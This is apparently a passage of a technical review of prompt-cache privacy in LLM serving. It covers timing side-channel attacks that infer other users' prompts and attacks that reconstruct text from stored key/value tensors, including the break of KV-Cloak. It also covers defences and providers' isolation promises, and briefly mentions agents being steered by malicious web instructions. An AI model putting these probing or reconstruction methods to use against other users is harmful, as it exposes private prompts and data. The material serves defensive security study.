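| Chu and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | TTFT 2.3–8.9% longer |
| Chu and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | TTFT 8.3–38.9% longer |
| Yan and Zhang | 14B model, public instructions from 500 simulated users | Median TTFT 44–46% longer |
| Yan and Zhang | Llama 3 8B, 64 tenants with one shared prefix, 8 requests per second | TTFT 86 → 88 ms |
| Yan and Zhang | The same, 16 requests per second | TTFT 542 → 1,858 ms |
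| Sun and Xiao | Eight server instances at full load | Throughput 5.5% lower |

Load explains much of the spread. At 8 requests per second, the server had enough spare capacity to recompute the shared prefix for each user. At 16, recomputing it used all the processor's capacity, and requests queued. The amount of text users share also matters. In the three datasets that Chu and colleagues examined, reuse between users ranged from 9% to 63%, whereas nearly all the cache hits in Alibaba's real traffic came from the same user's earlier requests. Tests built around a common prompt therefore probably overstate the slowdown for an ordinary chat service.

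Giving each account its own cache does not protect people who share an account, such as a reseller's customers, from one another. In the *Isonomy* paper, Sun and Xiao argue that someone allowed to send requests billed to an account should not be able to learn anything about the account's other requests. They also consider stolen keys and AI agents, which can pick up malicious instructions from a web page and send requests that nobody reviews. A separate salt for every request would prevent these leaks, but no request could then reuse another's cached state. Schemes such as KV-Cloak instead protect the stored tensors from someone who can read the server's memory.

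### Salting where prompts diverge

A salt in the first block also separates text that nobody needs to hide. KVGov, the system that Addagada proposes, can instead add the salt at the first block where customers' prompts differ. In the example of the clinics, this is block 5:

$$h_5=H(\text{salt},\,h_4,\,b_5)$$

Blocks 1 to 4 keep their shared hashes, so both clinics can use them. Block 6 and all later blocks inherit the salt from block 5.

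Addagada uses the earlier TTFT measurements on an A100 processor to estimate the saving. A shared opening of 2,000 tokens followed by 119 private ones would save an estimated 41.2 milliseconds, or 93% of the benefit of full sharing. With a shared opening of 1,500 tokens, the estimate falls to 63% of that benefit. Nobody has measured either case, because vLLM has no setting for placing the salt at a later block.

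The security tests were also simulations, in which every cache hit took 5 milliseconds and every miss took 50. Over 1,000 trials, salting cut the simulated attacks' success rate from 100% to zero. Addagada acknowledges that this outcome was fixed in advance, since the simulated attacker could never match a salted entry. The case for salting depends on the hash function, and the simulation is more useful for judging weaker measures. For example, clearing the cache at the end of each session still let the PromptPeek attack succeed 19.5% of the time and InputSnatch 9.8%, because an attacker could probe while the session was open.

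Addagada argues that a hit on the shared opening reveals nothing, since every customer who sends it gets one. Sun and Xiao point out that a hit on a public prompt or document still shows that someone used it recently, which could help an attacker monitor a user's activity or estimate an application's popularity. How much a hit reveals about one customer depends on how many customers there are. If thousands of clinics use the assistant, a hit on its system prompt reveals almost nothing about any one of them, but if only A and B use it, B can tell when A has been working.

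Someone also has to choose where the private region begins. If an application inserts a patient's name into the middle of its system prompt, the region must begin there. Addagada suggests starting it at the first block that contains personal information, or wherever the operator's sharing policy requires.

Application developers who can't change the serving software can put a unique session identifier early in the prompt, a cruder defence recommended in NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache*. Like a salt in the first block, the identifier prevents different sessions from reusing each other's cached state for anything that follows it.

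### Sharing text that a classifier judges harmless

SafeKV, which Chu and colleagues built on the serving program SGLang, automatically controls which cached blocks customers can share. It marks every new block as private to its creator, then checks the text in the background and lets other customers use the block if it finds nothing sensitive. A slow check delays sharing but not the reply.

The check has up to three stages. Fixed rules first look for patterns such as email addresses and identity numbers. They take about 0.1 milliseconds but are only 37–39% accurate on their own. A small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, then checks for less obvious personal information, with about 97% accuracy on the test data and an average delay of 113 to 125 milliseconds. If its result is uncertain, the large model that serves customers checks the text together with the recent conversation. Fewer than 8%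 of requests reach the third stage.

Chu and colleagues give the probability that a sensitive block becomes shareable as

$$P_{\text{leak}}=\alpha_1\cdot\alpha_{2|1}\cdot\alpha_{3|12}$$

where each factor is the share of sensitive blocks that one stage misses among those the earlier stages have missed. The product looks reassuringly small, but the third stage sees only the cases about which the small model has doubts. If the small model is confidently wrong, the large one never gets a chance to correct it. This could matter for long conversations, where the small model's accuracy fell to about 50%, while DeepSeek-R1 in the third stage exceeded 90%.

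SafeKV also monitors the ratio of distinct users to hits for each shared block and makes the block private again if the pattern looks like probing. In a test with five-second windows, the attacker could tell hits from misses until this safeguard triggered, and afterwards did no better than chance. The paper contradicts itself about the trigger, since SafeKV reacts when the ratio rises above a threshold in one passage and when it stays below a threshold in another.

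The main security result was that attackers could not reliably tell cache hits from misses in more than 94% of test windows, averaged over several models. The attackers could open several accounts and adapt their guesses to the response times they saw. But the private text came from a ready-made collection of personal data, and Chu and colleagues did not test the detector against an adversary who adapts to it. The figure therefore applies to familiar kinds of personal information. A merger plan may contain none, so its protection would depend on the operator having listed the right project names in the rules.

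On a server with eight NVIDIA H20 processors and 16 requests per second, SafeKV's throughput was between 1.36 and 2.66 times that of per-user isolation. In multi-turn chats on DeepSeek-R1, TTFT was 118% longer under isolation than under full sharing, but only 34% longer under SafeKV. These gains depend heavily on the workload. In the *Isonomy* test, separation by account reduced throughput by only 5.5%, so no sharing scheme could have gained more than about 6% over it. When all users had the same system prompt of about 8,192 tokens, the simpler rule of sharing the system prompt and isolating everything else was slightly faster than SafeKV. An operator whose customers share little beyond a system prompt therefore doesn't need a classifier.

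### Responding to suspicious requests

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) monitors how people use the cache rather than its contents. It lets all users share the cache, records who created each prefix, flags prefixes that several users reuse in a suspicious way, and blocks further reuse of only those prefixes. It turns this protection off when response times would not reveal a cache hit. Pennas and colleagues found that the timing gap between cache hits and misses grows with prefix length and model size, shrinks on faster processors, and nearly disappears under heavy load, when queueing accounts for most of the delay.

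An implementation in vLLM reportedly achieves up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% lower latency than user isolation. However, the system can flag suspicious reuse only after it occurs, so the first hit may already have confirmed what an attacker wanted to know.

Mirage, by Yan and Zhang, also monitors behaviour, but responds by delaying replies while leaving the cache shared. Random delays would not be enough, since an attacker can average them out over repeated measurements. Chu and colleagues object that padding hits until they resemble slow misses would remove most of the benefit of caching. Yan and Zhang answer that a delay loses only part of that benefit, because the customer waits longer but the processor still skips the work and can serve someone else.

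Mirage scores each user on how many new continuations they try after a sensitive prefix. By default, the first gets a reply at normal speed. A second in quick succession pushes the user's score over a threshold, and Mirage then delays replies under that prefix, for both cache hits and misses. It releases them no earlier than a target time, which is the time by which 97% of recent misses would have produced a first token, plus a safety margin. It delays every token in a reply by the same amount, because delaying only the first would release the next few in a telltale burst. The score fades over time, and a user who has just crossed the threshold needs about 138 seconds without requests to drop back to it.

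Yan and Zhang tested Mirage on NVIDIA A40 processors with 500 artificial medical consultations and three models of 1.8 to 14 billion parameters. On the largest model, Mirage cut the success rate of the Early Bird attack from 92.4% to 0.2%, InputSnatch from 59.4% to 0.4%, and OptiLeak from 68.8% to zero. Separate caches protected equally well, so Mirage's advantage is speed. In the test with 64 tenants and 16 requests per second, TTFT was 611 milliseconds with Mirage, 542 with no defence and 1,858 with separate caches. Legitimate users can still trigger the delays. When all users shared a single budget, Mirage delayed 93% of harmless requests, from 25 milliseconds to 87. Giving each user a separate budget removed these delays, but Yan and Zhang showed this only in a simulation.

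They describe the defence as provable. The proof assumes the following:

- The system has classed the prefix as sensitive, counts every guess against that same prefix, and has already started delaying replies.
- For a given arrival time of the first token, the gaps between later tokens follow the same distribution whether the request was a hit or a miss.
- The distributions of first-token times for hits and misses differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event.

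It follows that a single delayed reply reveals at most $\delta$ bits about whether the request was a hit. Suppose a secret has $H$ bits of uncertainty and the attacker has already received $N$ replies without delay, each worth at most one bit. To recover the secret with near certainty, the attacker then needs a total number of probes $k$ of at least

$$k\ \ge\ N+\frac{H-N}{\delta}$$

An eight-digit account number has about 26.6 bits. With one undelayed reply and $\delta=0.06$, Yan and Zhang's estimate, recovering the number takes at least about 427 probes.

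The third assumption largely determines the result, because it amounts to assuming that hits and misses look nearly alike. Yan and Zhang obtained the $\delta$ of 0.06 by training a classifier to tell hits from misses on the smallest model, where it reached an AUC of 0.53. A better classifier might find a larger difference. One of their own did, reaching an AUC of up to 0.63 when given the timing of every token on the 14-billion-parameter model. The same rough conversion would give a $\delta$ of 0.26 and a minimum of about 100 probes.

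The guarantee also excludes the first reply, which is not delayed. That one reply is enough for an attacker to check a single known account number, though it hardly helps one trying to reconstruct an unknown number. Operators can set Mirage to delay the first reply too. On Llama 3 8B, this raised the TTFT for a legitimate first request from about 150 milliseconds to 417.

### Hiding every hit

Isonomy delays every cache hit on text from outside the customer's own sharing group, including the first, and releases the reply when it would have been ready after a miss. This time is hard to determine in a cluster because the system normally sends a request to a machine that already holds its prefix, and without the hit the request might have gone to another machine with a longer queue. Isonomy first works out which machine would have received the request, using only the cache entries that the customer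 is allowed to know about. It then either predicts how long that machine would have taken or runs a placeholder request there, using the placeholder's time for other customers' work where possible.

Sun and Xiao tested the system on eight server instances, with every request isolated from the others. They measured an attacker's advantage as $\varepsilon$, where the probability of correctly telling a cache hit from a miss is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/2$. The estimated advantage fell from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07, which lowers the attacker's maximum accuracy from 99% to 53.5%. The version that predicts the delay kept 98.4% of the throughput of unprotected sharing, compared with 94.5% for separate caches for each account. It increased the 90th-percentile time to first token by up to a quarter of a second.

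This protects only the timing of the request that gets the hit, but a hit can also speed up the requests queued behind it. Sun and Xiao concluded in *Where the Savings Go* that, on a server with a constant backlog of prompts, a defence based on delays would have to slow every processing step that might contain a hit. Isonomy avoids this slowdown by assuming that customers cannot detect how much work the service is doing for others.

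Researchers seldom check such assumptions on commercial services. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies and found that defences were evaluated on production services less than half as often as attacks. Sun and Xiao tested their assumptions on the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They sent either a very long prompt or one of 64 tokens, and looked for a difference in the response times of other requests sent at around the same time. The prompt's own TTFT revealed its length, with an estimated advantage of 0.79 to 0.997. For requests sent just afterwards, the estimates were indistinguishable from zero, with upper bounds of 0.019 to 0.037. The result covers only the routes and periods they tested, and a company with a few servers of its own would have to repeat the test.

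If this defence worked perfectly, only the provider would benefit from sharing cached text between customers. Sun and Xiao proved that any benefit a customer can observe from other people's cached text also reveals information about that text. Isonomy therefore reports and bills a hidden hit as a miss. The customer gets no faster reply or discount, but the provider's processor is free sooner.

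## What API providers promise about cache isolation

Customers of a commercial API cannot install any of these defences themselves. They depend on the provider to isolate caches, and usually know how it does so only from a few sentences in a guide about prices and speed. In 2024 Gu and colleagues found seven providers sharing caches between different customers. Most large providers now state in their documentation that they do not do this, but they differ in how finely they divide caches within one customer's account and in where and how long they keep the data.

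### Where each provider draws the line

OpenAI does not share caches between organizations (its term for customers' accounts), and a request in one processing region cannot reuse a cache from another. Anthropic does not share caches between organizations either. On its own Claude API, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry, it also separates the caches of different workspaces, which are divisions a customer can create within an organization. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, Claude's caches are separated only by organization.

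Google isolates cached data for its own Gemini models by project number and never shares it between projects. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, does not share caches between Azure subscriptions. When it announced its cache, DeepSeek (2024) promised that each user's part is "isolated and logically invisible to others", but it does not repeat this promise in its current guide, *Context Caching*.

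Companies that host open-weight models vary more in what they promise. Fireworks keeps a separate cache for each account on its serverless service, where many customers use the same machines. All requests to a dedicated deployment, which one customer rents, share a cache by default. DeepInfra lets customers pay to keep a prefix for a fixed time, and ties that prefix to the account and a key the customer supplies. Weights & Biases promises no boundary by default, and requests with the same opening may reuse each other's cache on shared infrastructure unless the customer sets a cache salt.

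Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several companies, has the least informative document on cache isolation of the large clouds. AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference*, in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, covers cache markers, minimum lengths and billing in detail, but does not specify the isolation boundary, where the cache is stored or how it is encrypted.

Each table entry has a date because companies often revise these documents. "Not stated" means the answer is not in the company's caching documents, though it might be in its contracts. The last column covers zero data retention (ZDR), a contractual setting under which a provider does not keep prompts and replies after answering.

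| Provider and date | Isolation boundary | Default lifetime | Storage | Encryption | Customer controls | Under ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 and 23 Nov 2026 | Organization and processing region | GPT-5.6 and later: at least 30 minutes; tensors kept 24 hours at most | May use local storage on GPU machines | Stored tensors encrypted | Lifetime, cache keys, opt-out per request on newer models; no manual clearing | Permitted; encrypted tensors may remain up to 24 hours |
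| Anthropic, 5 Dec 2026 | Organization; also workspace on some platforms | At least 5 minutes, renewed by use | Memory only | Not stated | Mostly opt-in; 5 minutes or 1 hour | Eligible |
| Google Cloud, 30 and 31 Oct 2026 | Project | 24 hours at most | Memory; also at rest for four models | Google's default encryption at rest; no customer-managed keys | Can turn off storage at rest or all automatic caching | Customer must review cache settings |
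| Microsoft Azure, 28 May 2026 | Subscription | GPT-5.4 and older: usually 5–10 idle minutes; newer: up to 24 hours | Memory; local storage on GPU machines for the longer setting | Not stated | Choice of lifetime on some models; no opt-out | Not stated |
| Amazon Bedrock, 10 Oct 2026 | Not stated by AWS; organization for Claude, according to Anthropic | 5 minutes for Claude and Nova; 30 for newer GPT models | Not stated | Not stated | Cache markers; 1 hour on some models | Not stated |
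| DeepSeek, 11 June and 26 Nov 2026 | User (promise of Aug 2024); end user if the developer supplies an identifier | Usually hours to days after last use | Disk | Not stated | Identifier for each end user | Not stated |
| Fireworks, 7 June 2026 | Account if serverless; none within a dedicated deployment | Several minutes to several hours | Not stated | Not stated | Isolation key | Not stated |
| DeepInfra, 10 Aug 2026 | Account and cache key, for paid retention | No fixed time; 5 minutes or 1 hour if paid | Not stated | Not stated | Cache key and lifetime | Not stated |
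| Weights & Biases, 27 July 2026 | None promised | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Cache salt | Not stated |

Groq and Cerebras publish shorter, undated descriptions of their caching. Groq keeps prefixes in volatile memory and drops them after two hours without use. Cerebras reuses cached blocks only within an organization. It guarantees to keep them for five minutes and may keep them for up to an hour.

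Some of the lifetimes in the table are minimums and others are maximums. Anthropic's five minutes is a minimum, after which it deletes entries "promptly, though not immediately". Each use restarts the five minutes, and Anthropic gives no maximum, so a prefix reused every four minutes could stay in memory all day. Google's 24 hours is a maximum, counted from when the entry is written. OpenAI sets both. A developer can pay to raise the minimum from 30 minutes to 12 hours, but according to OpenAI's data policy, this setting does not control how long it keeps the tensors, which is at most 24 hours either way.

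### The same model on another platform

A company can lose cache isolation between its teams by changing platforms, even if it keeps the same model. Suppose its legal and medical teams use Claude through Anthropic's own API, each in its own workspace. Neither team can get a cache hit on the other's prompts. If the company moves both teams to Bedrock, they can get hits on each other's prompts, because Anthropic says Claude caches there are isolated by organization, not by workspace.

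This is easy to miss because Bedrock also has workspaces, which AWS's *Workspaces (Anthropic-compatible)* describes as "application-level isolation" for AI workloads. The document lists their functions as tracking costs, monitoring use and controlling access, but does not mention caches. Anthropic's caching guide also does not define what counts as an organization on Bedrock, where a large company may have many separate AWS accounts.

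The two platforms also differ in when they cache. On Anthropic's API, a developer normally has to request caching, although Anthropic automatically caches the results of some tools, such as web search. On Bedrock, Claude models also support implicit caching, where the service tries to reuse prompt openings without being asked.

### Longer storage by default

Several providers now keep caches for longer, and on disks or other storage that survives a restart. Google, for example, held automatic caches only in memory in May 2026, according to its *Vertex AI and zero data retention*, but had added a second, durable tier by the end of October. When memory fills up, the service now moves a prefix to durable storage instead of discarding it, so a request hours later can still get a hit. This is the default for Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the cybersecurity versions of both.

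OpenAI has made a similar shift. On Azure, GPT-5.4 and older models keep caches in memory by default, while newer models use the 24-hour setting and do not support memory-only caching. On OpenAI's own service, requesting memory-only caching for GPT-5.5 returns an error.

DeepSeek has stored caches on disk since it introduced the feature in August 2024. It said the compressed attention state of its V2 model made the cache small enough to store on cheap disks. Shrinking a cache therefore doesn't necessarily reduce exposure, because a smaller cache also costs less to keep.

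Longer storage gives a prober more time to find a match. Google's second tier does not widen the boundary, which remains the project.

Where cached data is held can also depend on the type of endpoint or deployment. Google's regional endpoints keep durable data in the chosen location, but requests through the global endpoint, and their cached data, may be served from any region. Microsoft guarantees that extended caches stay within a region for only its two regional deployment types. A customer legally required to keep data in one country has to check the endpoint or deployment type as well as the caching policy.

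### Whether a cache counts as retained data

Strictly interpreted, zero data retention means that a provider keeps nothing derived from a prompt after sending the reply. Prompt caching conflicts with this because it stores attention state computed from the prompt for use in later requests. Providers resolve the conflict in different ways.

Anthropic allows caching under zero data retention (ZDR) because, it says, it does not store the text of prompts or replies and holds the tensors and hashes of cached content only in memory. OpenAI also allows caching under ZDR but lists it as a limitation. Its data policy says that ZDR-eligible endpoints keep no customer content as application state, with exceptions that include encrypted key and value tensors, which may stay on GPU machines for up to 24 hours. On older models that support both memory-only and 24-hour caching, the default is memory-only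 for customers with ZDR and 24-hour for everyone else. Newer models don't offer that choice.

On GPT-5.6 and later, a developer can still keep a request from reading or writing to the cache by switching the request to explicit mode and marking nothing for storage. The developer has to do this for each request, whatever the account's retention setting.

Google used to have the strictest policy. The October 2025 version required customers to disable data caching to achieve zero data retention (ZDR). The current version, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, still lists implicit caching among the areas where customers must act, but it offers two settings. One turns off durable storage but keeps caching in memory, and the other turns off both. Google recommends the first to organizations whose policies forbid storing customer data at rest, but does not state plainly whether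 it is enough for ZDR. Anyone who needs certainty would have to turn off both durable storage and in-memory caching, and avoid creating named caches by hand.

On Bedrock, AWS lets customers set a retention mode of "none" for an account or project, and then blocks requests to models that require retention. The mode governs prompts and outputs, but AWS does not say in its caching guide whether it also covers the cached attention tensors.

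Clark (2025), in *Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?*, defended a looser standard for zero data retention (ZDR) on behalf of OpenRouter, the relay service. OpenRouter counts an endpoint as ZDR-compliant if it persistently stores only an automatic cache of tensors. Clark called Google's position at the time "overly conservative" and argued that customers who ask for ZDR do not mean to switch off caching. His two main reasons were that the tensors last only briefly and that no one could recover meaningful user data from them in that form.

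The second reason is weak. Luo and colleagues reconstructed prompts from caches using the model's weights, and Clark acknowledges that recent work had challenged the belief that this was impossible. His point about duration is stronger, especially where the provider encrypts what it writes to disk. But it supports a policy of short retention without showing that nothing is retained, which may matter to a customer who has promised clients zero retention.

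Clark also reports that many more providers move caches to solid-state disks than advertise a discount for cached tokens, because caching saves them money whether or not they pass the savings on to customers. The lack of an advertised discount is therefore poor evidence that a service keeps no cache.

### End users who share an account

Providers draw all these boundaries between paying accounts. The users of a company's application share its account, so unless the company separates them, one user can test guesses about another's text even if the provider keeps its promise. Song and colleagues did this with their document summarizer.

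With long documents, the timing signal can be obvious without a statistical test. In its 2024 announcement, DeepSeek gave the example of a largely repeated 128,000-token prompt, where caching cut the wait for the first token from 13 seconds to half a second.

Some providers' matching rules limit what a user can learn from the cache. Anthropic's system, and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and later, match only at set points, such as the end of a message, so a prober cannot reconstruct a message word by word. DeepSeek also requires a complete match with a stored unit, but when it detects a common opening in several requests, it stores that opening as a separate unit. DeepInfra rounds the length of a match down to a multiple of a set number of tokens, which is as large as 8,192 on one model. These rules exist for efficiency, and they do little to stop someone who already has a document from finding out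 whether a colleague has uploaded it.

Google advises developers of AI agents to scope cached prompts and outputs to each user session and to align cache boundaries with users' permissions. Google says this is meant to prevent an agent from reusing one user's cached credentials or data for another. Google's customers can also create named caches, which last 60 minutes by default and have no maximum lifetime. A request includes the contents of a named cache by giving its name. If an application gave the wrong name, the model could use another user's data directly in its answer, and nobody would have to guess the data from response times. The developer decides which request uses which named cache and can delete the caches. For automatic caching, Google's guide recommends session boundaries but doesn't name a setting that creates them, and the boundary it documents is the project.

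Other providers offer a setting for separating end users, but settings with the same name can do different things. DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation* describes an identifier for each end user that isolates KV caches "for privacy management". Fireworks and Weights & Biases provide a value that must match before two requests can share a cache. OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepInfra, Cerebras and Mistral all have a setting called `prompt_cache_key`, but they document several different effects for it.

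| Provider | Setting | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | `user_id` | Isolates the KV caches of end users |
| Fireworks | `prompt_cache_isolation_key` | Prevents sharing between requests with different keys |
| Weights & Biases | `cache_salt` | Prevents sharing between requests with different salts |
| DeepInfra | `prompt_cache_key` | Ties a retained prefix to the account and key |
| OpenAI | `prompt_cache_key` | Separates cache accounting; also guides routing on models before GPT-5.6 |
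| Microsoft | `prompt_cache_key` | Influences routing, to improve hit rates |
| Cerebras | `prompt_cache_key` | Gives the system a routing hint |
| Mistral | `prompt_cache_key` | Raises the chance of a hit |

A developer who learned the setting from OpenAI's guide and used it on Cerebras would have no documented protection there. Routing can separate users by accident, because different machines hold different caches, but two users' requests may also reach the same machine. Fahey made this objection to OpenAI's key in late 2025, calling it a routing hint that would reduce sharing without guaranteeing isolation.

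OpenAI now also recommends a distinct key for each customer or user of an application, partly to help prevent cache-hit probing. In one passage of the guide, it describes the key as separating "cache reuse between groups of requests". Elsewhere, it repeatedly describes the result of using distinct keys as separate cache accounting, which makes cached-token counts and bills easier to explain.

The cache hits and misses that OpenAI reports may not match whether a request actually reused stored tensors. According to OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics*, a changed key can appear as a miss in the usage figures "without a physical cache miss". Similarly, OpenAI's minimum cache lifetime determines who gets the discounted price, but does not guarantee that a request reuses stored tensors or gets a faster reply.

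OpenAI says that separate keys help prevent probing. It does not say whether a request with one key can physically reuse tensors computed under another, or whether the reply would then arrive sooner. These documents therefore give developers no guarantee about response times.

### Relays between the customer and the provider

A relay such as OpenRouter is an extreme case of many users behind one account, because its users are separate companies that may not know they share it. Even if the relay and the provider each describe their own systems accurately, these companies may still not be isolated from one another in the cache.

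On 14 November 2025, Fahey told OpenRouter about the cache sharing he had found, and on 12 December he sent a draft of his paper. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to his code, but did not respond after he granted it. OpenRouter's caching guide of June 2026 explains how it routes each account's conversation back to the same provider to get more cache hits, but does not address whether one customer can get a hit on another's text. Sun and colleagues still found hits across customers that summer.

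Fahey proposes that relays pass on a separate identifier for each customer and that providers keep the caches for different identifiers separate. DeepSeek, Fireworks and DeepInfra already document settings that could serve this purpose. Until a relay commits to using them, its customers can supply their own provider keys. This restored isolation in Fahey's tests, but customers who do it lose some of the relay's convenience and pricing advantages.

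### How strong the promises are

Fireworks and Anthropic describe cache isolation most clearly. Fireworks states the boundary for each type of service and warns that sharing on dedicated deployments creates a risk of timing attacks, though it calls the risk minor. Anthropic lists the boundary for each platform, including Bedrock, whose customers could not otherwise find it. OpenAI is clear about separation between organizations but not about what its keys separate within one. The most serious omission is in AWS's guide, which covers billing in detail but does not state the boundary.

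OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft promise strong cache isolation by default between unrelated customers who deal with them directly. Weights & Biases is the exception in the table, because its customers must set a salt to get any stated isolation. None of the nine services promises to separate users of the same application unless the developer takes some action, and those users cannot see whether the developer has done so.

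Providers differ most in how much control they give customers. Google lets customers turn off durable storage or all automatic caching for a project, but they have to ask its account team to turn off durable storage for a whole organization. They also cannot hold the encryption keys for that storage. Anthropic's caching is mostly opt-in, so a cautious developer has less to turn off. OpenAI offers an opt-out on newer models but no way to delete an existing entry, so a developer who caches something by mistake has to wait for it to expire. Microsoft offers no opt-out on Azure and lets customers choose a shorter cache lifetime only on some older models, so customers using the newest models have the least choice.

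Independent tests are few and cover only some of the promises. Anyone with two accounts can test whether the accounts share a cache. Fahey's results, for one model each at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025, support the claim that these providers keep accounts separate. Such results should not be treated as permanent, because Sun and colleagues later observed apparent sharing between two teams at an unnamed provider. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Fahey tested Anthropic's boundary between workspaces, DeepSeek's end-user identifiers or OpenAI's cache keys. The cache keys would be hard to test because the usage figures may report a miss when no physical miss occurred, and timing has proved unreliable at OpenAI.

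Customers cannot tell from response times and token counts whether a provider encrypts its tensors, keeps them out of permanent storage or deletes them on schedule, so they depend on the provider's word or on someone with inside access. Clark writes that OpenRouter verified with the large clouds hosting proprietary models that they write no text or tokens to disk alongside the tensors, but he does not describe how OpenRouter checked.

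## What direct access to stored caches allows

Someone who can read the stored keys and values can reconstruct the text from them without timing any replies, and someone who can also write to the storage can change the context the model uses. Those with direct access are the company running the service, any cloud or storage company it rents from, and any intruder who has broken into either.

Luo and colleagues point out that someone who holds the cached tensors can check one token at a time. Matching whole blocks, which hampers timing attacks, therefore gives no protection against someone with this access.

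### Why keys and values reveal the text

In the first layer, a token's value vector depends only on the token and the model's weights. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, write it as

$$v(t)=W_V\,N(E[t])+\beta_V$$

where $E[t]$ is the vector the model assigns to token $t$, $N$ is a rescaling step, and $W_V$ and $\beta_V$ come from training. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each head has at most 128,000 possible first-layer values. Anyone with the weights can compute them all and see which token a stored vector belongs to.

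In deeper layers, the vectors also depend on the earlier tokens. Someone who has identified those tokens only has to find the next one. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, recovering a 1,000-token prompt this way takes at most 128 million comparisons ($1{,}000\times128{,}000$), compared with $128{,}000^{1000}$ to test every possible prompt of that length.

### Measured recovery

Luo and colleagues tested three ways of reconstructing a prompt:

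- **Inversion** reverses the matrix multiplication that produced the keys and values. It works only on the first layer, and mostly on older models whose matrices have an inverse.
- **Collision** computes the keys and values that candidate tokens would produce and compares them with the stored ones. It needs the cache of only one layer.
- **Injection** gives the cache back to the model and has the model restate the contents. It needs all the layers and often yields only the gist.

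The researchers used seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 samples from real chatbot conversations. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure on a scale from 0 to 1 how far two texts share the same words in the same order. The collision scores are for an attacker who had first studied the caches that known texts produce.

| Model attacked | Weights the attacker had | Inversion, first layer | Collision: first, middle, last layer | Injection |
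|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | The same | 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The same | 0.00 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B, from which it was trained | 0.00 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaMA 7B | 0.04 | 0.05, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 |

With the right weights, recovery was almost perfect. Without the preliminary study, the collision scores for Llama 3.1 8B fell to between 0.44 and 0.83, still high enough to expose much of a prompt. Luo and colleagues call the collision method universal and say it remains highly effective against a fine-tuned model when the attacker has only the original weights. Their figures support this for the first layer but not the middle one.

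These results suggest that storing tensors instead of text does not make prompts anonymous. The cache encodes the prompt, and the model's weights are enough to decode it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A thief who stole a proprietary model's caches but not its weights would probably recover little, as the failure on Llama 2 suggests, but the company running the model has both. Removing the account name from a cache entry doesn't anonymize it if the prompt names a patient.

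### KV-Cloak

Luo and colleagues also proposed a defence, KV-Cloak, which scrambles each block before storage:

$$K'=S\hat{P}(K+A)M$$

Here $K$ holds a block's keys, with one row per token, and the system scrambles the values the same way. The secret matrices $S$ and $M$ mix the rows and columns, $\hat{P}$ puts the rows in a new random order for every block, and $A$ is a secret marker that lets the system undo the scrambling. On protected caches, the output of all three reconstruction methods scored about as badly as random text. With the protection on, six models kept the same scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and their reading-comprehension scores changed by at most 0.006.

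KV-Cloak was attractive because it was fast, adding 15.4 milliseconds per gigabyte on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 3,021 for standard AES encryption. For the 0.66 GB cache of a 5,000-token prompt, that is about 10 milliseconds against 2 seconds. Computing the cache took 3,439 milliseconds per gigabyte, so AES would cancel most of the time saved by reusing it. Adding random noise was even faster than KV-Cloak but worked badly. On Llama 3.2 1B, noise that cut the reading-comprehension score from 0.46 to 0.26 still left collision scores above 0.96.

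In November 2026, Yi and colleagues broke KV-Cloak. Its security argument relied on the number of possible row orders, which is $16!$, or about 21 trillion, for a block of 16 tokens. But reordering identical rows changes nothing, so for some inputs an observer sees only 16 different results. KV-Cloak also reuses its other secrets across requests. The attack used the protected caches of both the attacker's own requests and other people's, and it recovered every token in the complete blocks of 3,000 real prompts, on eleven models with up to 32 billion parameters.

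The attack revealed which tokens each block contained but not their order. A language model used to reorder them put 29% in the right position and restored only one of 602 prompts exactly. But the order hardly matters for many secrets. In 100 invented requests containing a password, card number or similar item, the recovered tokens were enough to pick out the right item from 100 candidates 97.5% of the time.

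KV-Cloak's developers acknowledged the flaw on 17 November. The attack works only while both parties' requests use the same secrets. When Yi and colleagues replaced the secrets, recovery fell to 0.4%. They did not measure how often real deployments share secrets between parties. They also found that KV-Cloak disturbed the model more than the benchmark scores suggest. On two small models at 16-bit precision, only about 1% of continuations passed a check that required the same most likely next token and nearly the same scores for all tokens.

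They propose returning to ordinary encryption with a system called VeilKV. On Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts of 32 to 767 tokens, VeilKV took 103 to 555 milliseconds to protect a cache and 37 to 494 milliseconds to restore it. KV-Cloak took about 32 milliseconds to protect a cache and 51 to restore it. The figures for VeilKV and AES come from research prototypes, and an optimized system might be much faster. OpenAI says it encrypts the tensors it stores, so the overhead is evidently acceptable to at least one large service.

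### Serving the wrong cache

A server that looks up blocks by their hashes can load the wrong cache if two different texts have the same hash. The model then answers a prompt that the customer did not send.

vLLM had a weakness of this kind until early 2025. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, vLLM used Python's built-in hash function, and a change in Python 3.12 made part of its behaviour predictable. Someone who knew which prompts were in use could deliberately fill the cache with an entry that matched one of them. Accidental matches were not a practical concern. CIRCL's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), a copy of vLLM's own advisory, estimates one per trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 messages.

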